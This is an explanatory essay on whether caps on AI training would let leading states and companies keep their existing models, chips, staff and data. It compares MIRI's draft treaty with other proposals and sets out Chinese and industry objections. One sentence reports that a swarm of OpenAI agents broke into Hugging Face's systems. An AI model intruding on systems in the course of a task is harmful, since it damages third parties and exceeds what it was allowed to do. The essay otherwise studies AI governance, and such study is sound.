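# Caps on AI training and the advantages that leading states already hold

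## What does a limit on new AI training leave in place?

A cap on AI training forbids anyone to build a new AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have called for limits of this kind, or for an outright pause, because they fear that AI systems will become able to do great harm before anyone knows how to control them. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies made a milder call to slow down. Some proposals would bind the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead, as well as everyone else. Supporters cite this in answer to the suspicion that limits on a technology favor whoever already has it. But most of the limits apply to future development, and the leading companies would keep the models they have already built, along with their chips, staff and data.

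### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, which are set by training. The developer's software runs an enormous amount of text, images and other material through the model, measures how far each output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the model stops improving or the budget runs out. Developers then put the model through post-training, a further and usually smaller round of training that prepares it to follow instructions or use software tools. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. A developer pays for training once per model, while inference costs money each time anyone uses the model. Inference also brings in the revenue, because customers buy the answers and finished work.

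Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that serves as the field's common unit of computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at a precision common in training. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore occupy one H100 for about three hundred years, or 10,000 of them for just under two weeks if no chip ever sat idle. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 there were about thirty, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty against superhuman AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that expects such AI to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods.

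Governments can count chips more easily than they can police software. Most AI chips are designed by Nvidia and manufactured by a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Inspectors can visit the buildings that house large clusters of chips. A developer also knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. For these reasons, most proposals limit training computation, measured in FLOP. This is an imperfect proxy for ability because better methods reach the same ability with less training computation, a trend called algorithmic progress. A limit low enough to prevent dangerous models today may not be low enough in a few years, so MIRI's draft would also restrict some kinds of research.

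### Flow and stock

A limit on new AI training leaves existing models in place, much as a ban on drilling leaves existing wells. Suppose three farms in a dry valley have ten wells, three wells and none, and the valley council bans new drilling because the water table is falling. The ban applies to every farm, and in one sense it restricts the largest most, because that farm had the rigs and money to drill again next year. But each farm keeps the wells it had, so the largest can still pump from ten while the last has none.

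New wells drilled in a given period are a *flow*, and the wells that already exist are a *stock*. A ban on the flow leaves the stock alone unless a second rule covers it. Lawyers call it *grandfathering* when a rule lets existing holders keep something that newcomers may not acquire. Drafters sometimes do this on purpose, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a device before 1967. A limit on new training can have the same effect if it doesn't mention existing models.

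In AI the flow consists of new training runs and newly built chips. There are four main stocks.

Trained models are the most visible advantage that a cap on training leaves in place. The cap does not restrict inference, so the owner of a strong model can keep selling its work. The owner can also use the model to help make the next one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of that year, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors.

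Companies can also keep earning revenue from the chips they have already installed. They can use much the same hardware to train a model or to run one, so a halt in training frees capacity for customers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, considers a law requiring AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to outside customers. If that share were 100 percent, the law would amount to a pause at the frontier, because any chip not serving a customer would have to sit idle. The companies would still own all their chips and earn revenue from them.

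Skilled people are harder to count. Much of what they know is never published, including which methods failed and why. A limit on FLOP leaves them in their jobs and probably makes them more valuable, because when nobody may use more computation, whoever gets the most out of each permitted operation has the advantage. A cap that also restricts research, as MIRI's would, reduces this advantage, but people keep what they have already learned.

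Data, the remaining stock, includes the text a company has collected, the records of how people use its products, and the answers that models produce. Those answers are useful because a developer can train a weaker model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models in this way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Whoever is right, the dispute makes sense only if a leading model's answers are valuable. The stock of data keeps growing under a cap because every day of inference adds to it.

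### Three versions of the complaint

The *entrenchment charge* is the complaint that limits presented as safety measures lock in the lead of those already ahead. People who make it can mean different things, and a reply that refutes one version may not refute the others.

In one version, the rules are unequal because the leaders exempt themselves. The clearest recent case in AI is the rule on advanced chip exports that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, analyzes the rule. Eighteen allied countries would have had unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have had practically none. Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, could each have imported up to 49,901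 H100-equivalents through 2027, with a way for approved companies to import more. American companies would have had to keep at least half their AI computing at home and could have placed no more than 7 percent in any one country in the middle group, but the rule set no ceiling on how much they could build in the United States.

CSIS describes the aim as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier. The quota was a fixed amount of processing performance, equal to about 50,000 H100s or about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. It would have become more restrictive over time, because countries without a quota could buy as much of each new generation as they liked. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the resentment it caused is still a good guide to how countries see unequal rules that restrict them. CSIS contrasted telling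 a country "you were never going to win anyway" with telling it "you are not allowed to try".

Someone who complains about *unequal outcomes* accepts that the rules are the same for everyone but objects that the gap stays or widens. In the valley as first described, for example, one party has ten wells, another has three and a third has none, and the same ban applies to all of them.

The *unequal power* complaint is that the states ahead write the rules and later change them, while the rest lose whatever leverage they had. This complaint is especially strong for AI because algorithmic progress will make any FLOP threshold outdated, so somebody must keep revising it. In MIRI's draft treaty, a Coalition Technical Body revises the threshold. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, oversees that body, acts by unanimity and can veto its decisions. Other countries would be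 joining a treaty run by two members. They would also have given up the prospect of building strong models themselves, which is one of the few things a country outside the leading pair could have bargained with.

### Why bind the leaders, and why that may not settle it

A *leader-binding cap* applies to the leading states and companies as well as to those behind them. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has argued for something similar. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), she wants the United States to negotiate a freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control.

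A freeze that binds everyone equally removes the complaint about unequal rules. It could also make outcomes more equal, because the leader gives up the most. Suppose the leader has completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, its nearest follower has reached 10^26, and a treaty bans runs above 10^27. On paper, the follower can catch up by increasing its largest run tenfold, while the leader cannot go any further.

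If the ceiling is lowered to 10^26 FLOP, the same treaty has the opposite effect. The leader keeps a model trained with ten times the compute its follower may now use, and can run it day and night. The treaty's effect therefore depends heavily on how the ceiling compares with existing models, and a cautious drafter will want it low. MIRI would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold that about thirty models had crossed by 2025. Even the higher ceiling only permits the follower to train larger models. To do so, it needs chips and people, which the leader already has in quantity.

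### Who has made the charge

Most of the sharpest statements date from September 2026 and respond to Amodei's essay. He published it on 12 September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, but he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which gave Beijing an easy reply.

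On 13 September the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to the newsletter writer Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, it also claimed that the plan would hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" and would "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The same day, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 14 September the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Commerce Ministry took the essay as "further proof that the US is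 pursuing technological hegemony in AI". She points out that the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

Chinese researchers were more specific. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that Amodei concedes the need for China's cooperation while "explicitly seeking to widen the US technological lead over China". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that describing AI as decisive for national security turns a company into "strategic infrastructure", with a higher valuation and higher barriers around its industry. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), People's Daily's reprint of the Global Times article, quotes all three, so these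 are people a state newspaper selected. But Xiang's point does not depend on who printed it, and Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States, raised much the same question with the Associated Press. She asked, if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

All of these complaints are about unequal power and unequal rules, namely the export controls that deny China a flow of new chips. None of these Chinese statements includes the objection that an equal cap on training would leave the United States with its existing models and data centres. China's earlier position also concerned access. In February 2025, after the AI summit in Paris, Guo opposed "drawing ideological lines" and promised to help developing countries build their own capacity, according to The Nation's *China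 urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development*. CSIS predicted that well-funded countries in the middle would "bristle" at depending on Washington's goodwill, and it named Malaysia as the hardest hit. This is an American think tank's forecast, not a statement by any government.

The argument about stocks comes mostly from rival companies. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates and develops open-source AI tools, told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". He puts his institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, a gap that a freeze would make permanent. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would "lock in the advantage" of the few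 labs that "already have the most compute, capital, and distribution". Compute is one of the four stocks, while capital and distribution, meaning established routes to customers, are ordinary business assets.

Maya Mikhailov, head of Savvi AI, argues in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that the leading labs would benefit from a slowdown by selling the models they already have. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and most business customers, she says, "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". She adds that a slowdown invites regulation of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) and of Chinese models, which undercut the labs on price.

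Bellamy and Mikhailov agree about who would gain but disagree about the market. If customers want the strongest model, owning it during a freeze is very valuable, and a company six months behind cannot survive. If most customers don't need the strongest model, a follower with a cheaper one can survive the gap, and the danger to it is the regulation that might accompany a slowdown. The value of existing trained models under a cap depends largely on which view is right. Both men also have commercial interests, as do the leaders they criticise.

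Other critics mention incumbents and market power but do not say what the incumbents would keep. Perplexity, an AI search company, told NPR that people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves or close. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Of all these critics, only Bellamy, Frosst and Mikhailov name specific things the leaders would keep, and none of the three mentions skilled staff or data.

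President Trump objects from the opposite side. He fears that the United States would lose its lead in a slowdown, and he wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". His objection applies to a slowdown that binds only American companies, which Rice's negotiated freeze would avoid.

### What the leaders reply

Amodei says he has not proposed a freeze. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders check. If that is all that happens, the frozen market Bellamy warns of will not come about, and his criticism will depend on whatever limits governments and companies later agree on.

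The Anthropic co-founder wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This was a reassurance to his American competitors, but to a rival in Abu Dhabi or Beijing it reads as an admission that a slowdown would entrench the leaders. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and the People's Daily article quotes his hope that export controls and related measures would "widen America's lead significantly". In May 2026 Anthropic had already argued that a shortage of computing power was what held Chinese labs back, and that the United States might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by closing gaps in the controls and stopping distillation. Frosst also used the verb "lock in" in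 his September complaint.

So the leaders mostly defend keeping their lead on the ground that an authoritarian government with the strongest AI would be worse. Two commentators went further and suggested that the leaders could slow down without losing their lead. Alberto thinks China is too far behind to benefit from an American slowdown. MTS Live's *America First* suggests that the gap would survive if coordination among American labs also slowed open models elsewhere, and the labs kept progressing internally while releasing new abilities more slowly. The author calls this speculation. If it is correct, even a mild slowdown without a cap would produce unequal outcomes.

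In November, Amodei (2026) responded to the suspicion about motives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By his own account, Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He proposed laws with speed limits on AI that improves itself, continued to support export controls, and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi reads him as also saying that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and agrees. But Zvi objects that Amodei's main reason against a pause seems to assume that China would carry on. Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and Zvi asks him to answer that.

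## What would the published AI proposals let today's leaders keep?

Amodei's essays contain no treaty text, so we can't check clause by clause what the leaders would keep. The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as their best guess and expect negotiators to revise them.

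Article IV bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval, and smaller runs need not be reported. Post-training has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, which is the limit that applies to existing models.

### Models built before the agreement

Article II of the draft counts any training of a model that existed when the agreement entered into force as post-training, regardless of the kind of training. A company that finished a model the day before could therefore keep it, run it for as many customers as it likes, and train it further in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP each. On 10,000 H100s at full speed, such a run takes under three hours. Articles II and IV have no rule that adds up successive runs on the same model, although inspectors would have to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse.

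According to the proposal, between 50 and 100 models were already above the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, including about thirty above 10^25. A newcomer could use up to 10^24 FLOP for pre-training (the first large run) and 10^23 for post-training. The owner of a model above 10^25 would keep a model trained with roughly ten times as much computation or more, and would get the same post-training allowance as the newcomer.

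Scher and colleagues would leave these models alone partly for a practical reason. Many have public weights, so nobody could stop people from using them, whereas governments could prevent large modifications. This is a good reason to spare open-weight models, but it does not cover the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those run on large clusters that inspectors would be watching anyway, so a ban on running them would be about as enforceable as the rest of the agreement. For closed models, Scher and colleagues have to rely on their other argument, that existing AI is useful and, as they judged in August 2025, not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running.

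That judgement may no longer hold. Scher and colleagues also write that if an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training. Their 2025 draft does not control inference, because doing so would be more invasive. If Amodei is right that AI's help in building its successors is the main cause of the recent acceleration, then by Scher and colleagues' reasoning governments must now limit the running of the strongest models. Today's leaders would then lose part of the most valuable thing the draft lets them keep.

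Owners of existing models would also avoid much of the disclosure. Anyone starting a training run above 10^22 FLOP must hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. The owner of an older model need not reveal how it was made, and the draft has a register for chips but none for existing models. The Coalition Technical Body may test models that come out of declared training or post-training, but not older models that nobody trains further. Under Article XIII, parties have no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it.

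An old model can also improve without any change to its weights, for example through better prompts. Article VIII's list of restricted research covers training methods and does not mention prompting. The accompanying commentary says a ban would need to cover inference algorithms too. It notes that a new way of prompting could make an old AI perform much better, and it calls for the Technical Body to watch for this. Under the articles as they stand, the gain would go to whoever holds the model.

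A future cut-off date gives developers who see the agreement coming a reason to finish the largest training run they can before then. Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to adoption, and in the second stage the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs. Each country could then see a last-minute rush in the other, which would still be legal.

### Chips, and the right to replace them

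The draft is stricter about chips. It covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. According to MIRI, 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university lab has. Within 120 days, governments must find all such clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send the Technical Body a register with serial numbers where available. They must update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within a country, requires 14 days' notice and the Body's approval. Inspectors monitor the chips continuously on site, and if they cannot tell whether a facility is training illegally, the operator must switch the chips off.

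Chip owners would still own their chips. A company could keep running its existing services and charging for them; Scher and colleagues give today's ChatGPT as an example. They considered destroying chips but decided that monitoring made this unnecessary.

Consolidation would be hardest on small owners. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if the operator installed the required security and monitoring. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities, where their owners would use them remotely. The proposal describes this as not overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. That may be true, but a university lab would have to keep its chips in someone else's building, while the largest companies would at most have to accept inspectors in their own.

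Article VI lets the Executive Council limit the world's annual output of AI chips, to stop countries from building up a reserve before they leave the agreement. Any such limit should allow the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The replacement allowance matters more to the leaders than the limit does. AI chips typically last only a few years, so without new ones today's clusters would shrink even if nobody ordered cuts, but with replacement a leader can keep its stock indefinitely. Article VI has no formula for dividing the permitted output among countries. If everyone replaces like with like, each country keeps its initial share, and expansion would go to whoever could pay for it.

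Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval by the Technical Body, but this doesn't oblige any company or government to sell, so American export controls on China could apparently continue.

The rule for chipmaking machines is tighter. Any sale or transfer, even within a country, needs the consent of both council members, the United States and China. Washington could therefore stop ASML's machines from reaching China, as it tries to do now, but Beijing could also stop them from reaching a new factory in Arizona. No third country could build a chip industry with foreign machines unless both agreed. Existing factories could continue under monitoring, so the current distribution of chip production would be hard to change. Article VIII also restricts research into better fabrication methods and more efficient chips. The Technical Body's research division would have to decide whether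 this restriction would apply to China copying a process that TSMC already uses.

### People, methods and data

The research restrictions take more from the leaders than the chip clauses do. Article VIII covers research on better ways to train general-purpose AI and on methods for training it outside monitored facilities. The research division sorts this work into a banned category and a controlled one, which continues under monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The companies they name are American and Chinese, so most of the people who would have to stop their current research work for companies in the leading states. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they work and put auditors into high-risk organisations, including former AI research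 companies.

Article VIII also forbids anyone to teach, publish or fund banned research, which favours those who learned it earlier. If an engineer in California learned a sensitive training method before the agreement and the research division later bans it, she keeps her knowledge, but a student in Nairobi may neither learn the method from her nor try to rediscover it.

A second rule would instead make it harder for leaders to keep an advantage in training methods. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist that the Technical Body maintains. A company therefore can't use a secret method in new runs above that threshold until the Body has approved it, and the Body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A leader would have to choose between shelving the method and letting its main rival see it. The proposal lists the possible leak of sensitive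 information among the plan's drawbacks.

Followers might also lose the option of distillation, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Scher and colleagues list data generation among the methods of building frontier models, so the Technical Body could leave distillation off its whitelist. American companies that complain about Chinese distillation would welcome that.

### Who decides

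The vetoes of the United States and China cover much more than the training threshold. A university in India that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from inspectors representing both countries, who must be present at the facility, and either side could refuse or demand changes. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China are the only countries that could block a visit to a site on their own territory. The council also decides by consensus whether someone has broken the agreement, and it can order a violator to give up chips. Neither founding member could therefore be found in breach against its will.

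Amendments take effect once the council agrees. Other parties may make recommendations, which the council must consider but "is not obligated to adopt". The council can admit new members, but the MIRI summary describes it as consisting "initially and perhaps ultimately" of its two original members.

The arrangement has some counterweights. Each of the two states would run its own intelligence effort to check on the other, so blocking an inspection would at least arouse suspicion. Council members pay the regular budget, and they may invite other countries to join their discussions but not to vote. Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects who matters in AI today and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent.

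The same thresholds can come with quite different voting rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same ceilings for training and post-training, and the same rule that owners need not share their models. But its council has fifteen members, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by region. Nearly all its decisions need only a majority, and nobody has a veto. Any party, however small, can block an amendment. If the agency does not answer a request to train within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. The agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation.

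The website's treaty is probably the older version, because one note in the November draft still uses its name for the agency, the "International Superintelligence Agency". If so, the number of states with decision rights fell from fifteen to two, while the treatment of existing models stayed the same. Governments that object to a treaty run from Washington and Beijing could therefore ask for the fifteen-state council without giving up the cap, but they would still face the same unequal holdings of models.

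### What the leaders would give up

Scher and colleagues state in their introduction that the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This is an unusual offer from American authors, and several of the plan's clauses support the statement.

The cap is below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Neither was at the very front in 2025, and under the agreement nobody could train either again. A company whose business plan assumes ever larger runs would have to abandon it, and the companies with the largest clusters would lose the most planned work. They would also face the closest supervision, since the authors expect data centres that once did frontier training to need more monitoring than others. (Military and intelligence facilities might get lighter inspection, and the authors concede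 that countries could see this as unfair.)

The United States would also accept China as an equal on the council. It could no longer add to its lead by spending more, and it would need Chinese consent for new chipmaking machines. But it would keep the models and chips it had when the agreement began, so a country outside the leading pair would gain little from these concessions.

To justify a ceiling below the present maximum, the paper cites two treaties that reduced existing stocks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The AI draft sets its ceiling below many existing models but does not require any of them to be retired. It is closer to another treaty the paper mentions, the Threshold Test Ban of 1974,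 which limited new underground tests to 150 kilotons.

Only the withdrawal clause would take away what a country already holds. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, ship all its covered clusters and chipmaking machines to a place the council approves or make them permanently inoperable. It must also help to certify that it will be unable to deploy systems above the thresholds, which on a plain reading includes the models it was allowed to keep. So only members may keep older models and large clusters. The United States would have more to lose from this clause than almost any other country, if it could be enforced. The paper acknowledges that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty. It mentions stronger measures, such as switches that let each power shut down the other's clusters, but leaves them out of the draft.

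### How the other proposals compare

An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would, if read literally, have taken existing models away. It also put the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, but its Article II commits states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above that ceiling, which would have made GPT-4 illegal to own. The text has no cut-off date, exemption or transition period. Miotti may not have meant to go so far, because his abstract and his summary of the article mention only development. He also does not explain how a state would enforce a ban on possessing weights that anyone can download, the difficulty that led Scher and colleagues to exempt such models.

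Miotti's proposal is much milder on chips. Governments would report where they have large concentrations of advanced hardware and accept some verification, but there would be no limit on what they could hold or produce. An international agency would adjust the thresholds and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. However, the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating the agency. They also promise, in good faith, to share the benefits of safe AI. A state could leave on six months' notice without giving anything up.

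*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes mechanisms for pausing AI training rather than a treaty. Its "pause button" would halt training above a compute threshold, and the paper cites 10^25 FLOP as a figure regulators often use. The mechanisms include chips with built-in limits on computation, a global registry, checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas. Most of these ideas come from earlier MIRI work. The aim is to prevent dangerous models "from being trained and deployed in the first place", so the proposal concerns models that do not exist yet.

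The effect of some of these tools on existing advantages would depend on who controls them. A production quota with generous replacement would preserve today's shares, as in the MIRI draft. Beijing complains about export controls, which only work for states that control part of the supply chain. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to update the threshold, lowering it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation than before. This gives experts a larger role than MIRI's draft does, but governments would still have to agree on who sits on the panel.

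*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is a three-phase plan that begins with safety and would put a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The moratorium would be easier on the leaders if it stopped only new models than if it also covered the strongest ones already in service. In its brief for American policymakers, ControlAI prefers a three-tier licensing system that would cover both development and deployment, with a licence required to train above 10^25 FLOP. Unlike a cap, this system would let a leader that meets the safety requirements carry on. Regulators could also apply the deployment rules to models already in service.

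Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a higher training cap, 10^27 FLOP, with registration of American runs above 10^25. The United States would pause first and encourage other countries to follow, and it could lift the pause if they refused. In one respect the essay would restrict existing holdings more than MIRI's proposal, because it would also limit inference. It describes chips that run a model only for a metered amount of computation and then need fresh permission. Owners would keep their models' weights but could not run them if whoever controls the permission withheld it.

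Under a looser type of treaty, crossing a threshold leads to inspection but no automatic ban. *New AI safety treaty paper out* announces one version, in which auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A leader that passed its audits could keep building, so this design would do little to stop leaders from advancing or to help others catch up.

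| Proposal | New training | Models that already exist | Chips | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | None above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed from 10^22 | Owners keep and run them; post-training up to 10^23 FLOP a run | Owners keep them under inspection; the council may limit output to replacement and modest growth | The United States and China, each with a veto |
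| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Same ceilings; approval by default after 30 days | Same | Owners keep them under inspection; no clause limiting output | Majority of a 15-seat council for thresholds; any party can block an amendment |
| Miotti | None above 10^24 FLOP; regulation from 10^21 | Possession and use illegal above 10^24, if read literally | Governments report large concentrations; no limit on holdings or output | An agency that does not exist yet, with yearly conferences of all parties |
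| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None above a movable threshold | The plan is aimed at future models | Registry, built-in limits, export controls and production quotas | Regulators, on the advice of an expert panel |

The 2026 calls to slow down are less definite. Under the freeze that Susan Rice wants, anything already on sale could stay on sale. Amodei's pacing would not require any company to retire a model or give up a chip. His later suggestion of legal speed limits on AI that improves itself comes closer to restricting existing holdings, because it would limit what companies may do with models they already own. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's idea of reserving a share of computing for outside customers would take away some of the companies' control over how their chips are used.

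## How large are the existing advantages, and who holds them?

The United States holds roughly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and has developed about four-fifths of the largest models whose training computation outsiders have estimated. China is a distant second on both counts, and every other country has little. Nearly all of these figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of models, chips and data centres. It works mostly from company statements, press reports and satellite pictures, because companies publish few of the numbers. Chips are by far the best documented of the four stocks, and there is almost no documentation of data.

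### Models

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, has 33 entries and covers models up to about mid-2025. American companies developed 26 of them, if Google DeepMind, which is based in London, counts as American. OpenAI had eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI and the start-up Inflection had two each, and Nvidia had one. Four were Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two versions of Zhipu's GLM-4. Mistral, a French company, had two, and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one.

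Only two models on the list are above 10^26 FLOP. Training took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3 and perhaps 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the plausible range for Opus 4 starts at 5 × 10^25. The largest published estimate for any single run is about 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. But it also reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so companies have probably done larger runs without releasing enough information for an estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having limited data on closed models after early 2025. There appears to be no public estimate of training computation for any closed frontier model released in 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6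 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Extrapolating fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The American share shrinks as the threshold falls. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists just over half of the known models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025 as American and a quarter as Chinese, with the Chinese share growing. The European Union had 45 such models and the United Kingdom 41. At 10^24, where Scher and colleagues would put their cap, the American share is presumably between a half and four-fifths. But a count of models gives small and large ones equal weight. The writer Dror Poleg instead adds up the training computation of notable models in each year, using Epoch AI's data to August 2026. By that measure, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

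All of these estimates are least reliable for the companies that matter most. When a developer publishes the size of its model and of its training text, anyone can calculate the computation used in training, which is roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for every token, or word-piece, of text. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure on the list.

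Epoch AI often has to estimate the training computation of closed models from their benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose computation it knows, then reads off the computation that a closed model's scores imply. When it tested the method on models with known figures, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that took 10^24 FLOP, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It names another 22 models that may belong on the list.

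The developers know these numbers, so a treaty could require owners to declare each existing model and the computation used to train it. Undeclared models would be harder to find, because a model's weights are a file that fits on a few ordinary storage drives and gives off no heat or noise until somebody runs the model. Inspectors can test a model if the owner lets them, but they can't be sure they have seen every copy.

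Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and many owners allow it. In an older survey, Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, almost half of the models had weights that anyone could download, though most of those were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The strongest models mostly stay closed, and open ones trail them by some months. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on the institute's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

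Scher and colleagues estimated a similar gap in 2025. They guessed that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they thought the next country after China would need a couple of years. So the United States has a short lead over China in models, and both are much further ahead of everyone else, except for the models that other countries can download.

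### Chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Installation takes months, so perhaps only 12 to 16 million of that was running. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, gives a total of 17.1 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives its totals from chipmakers' earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Most of its ranges run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. Its unit, the H100-equivalent, reflects a chip's theoretical peak speed and ignores memory and networking. The database also does not account for retired chips.

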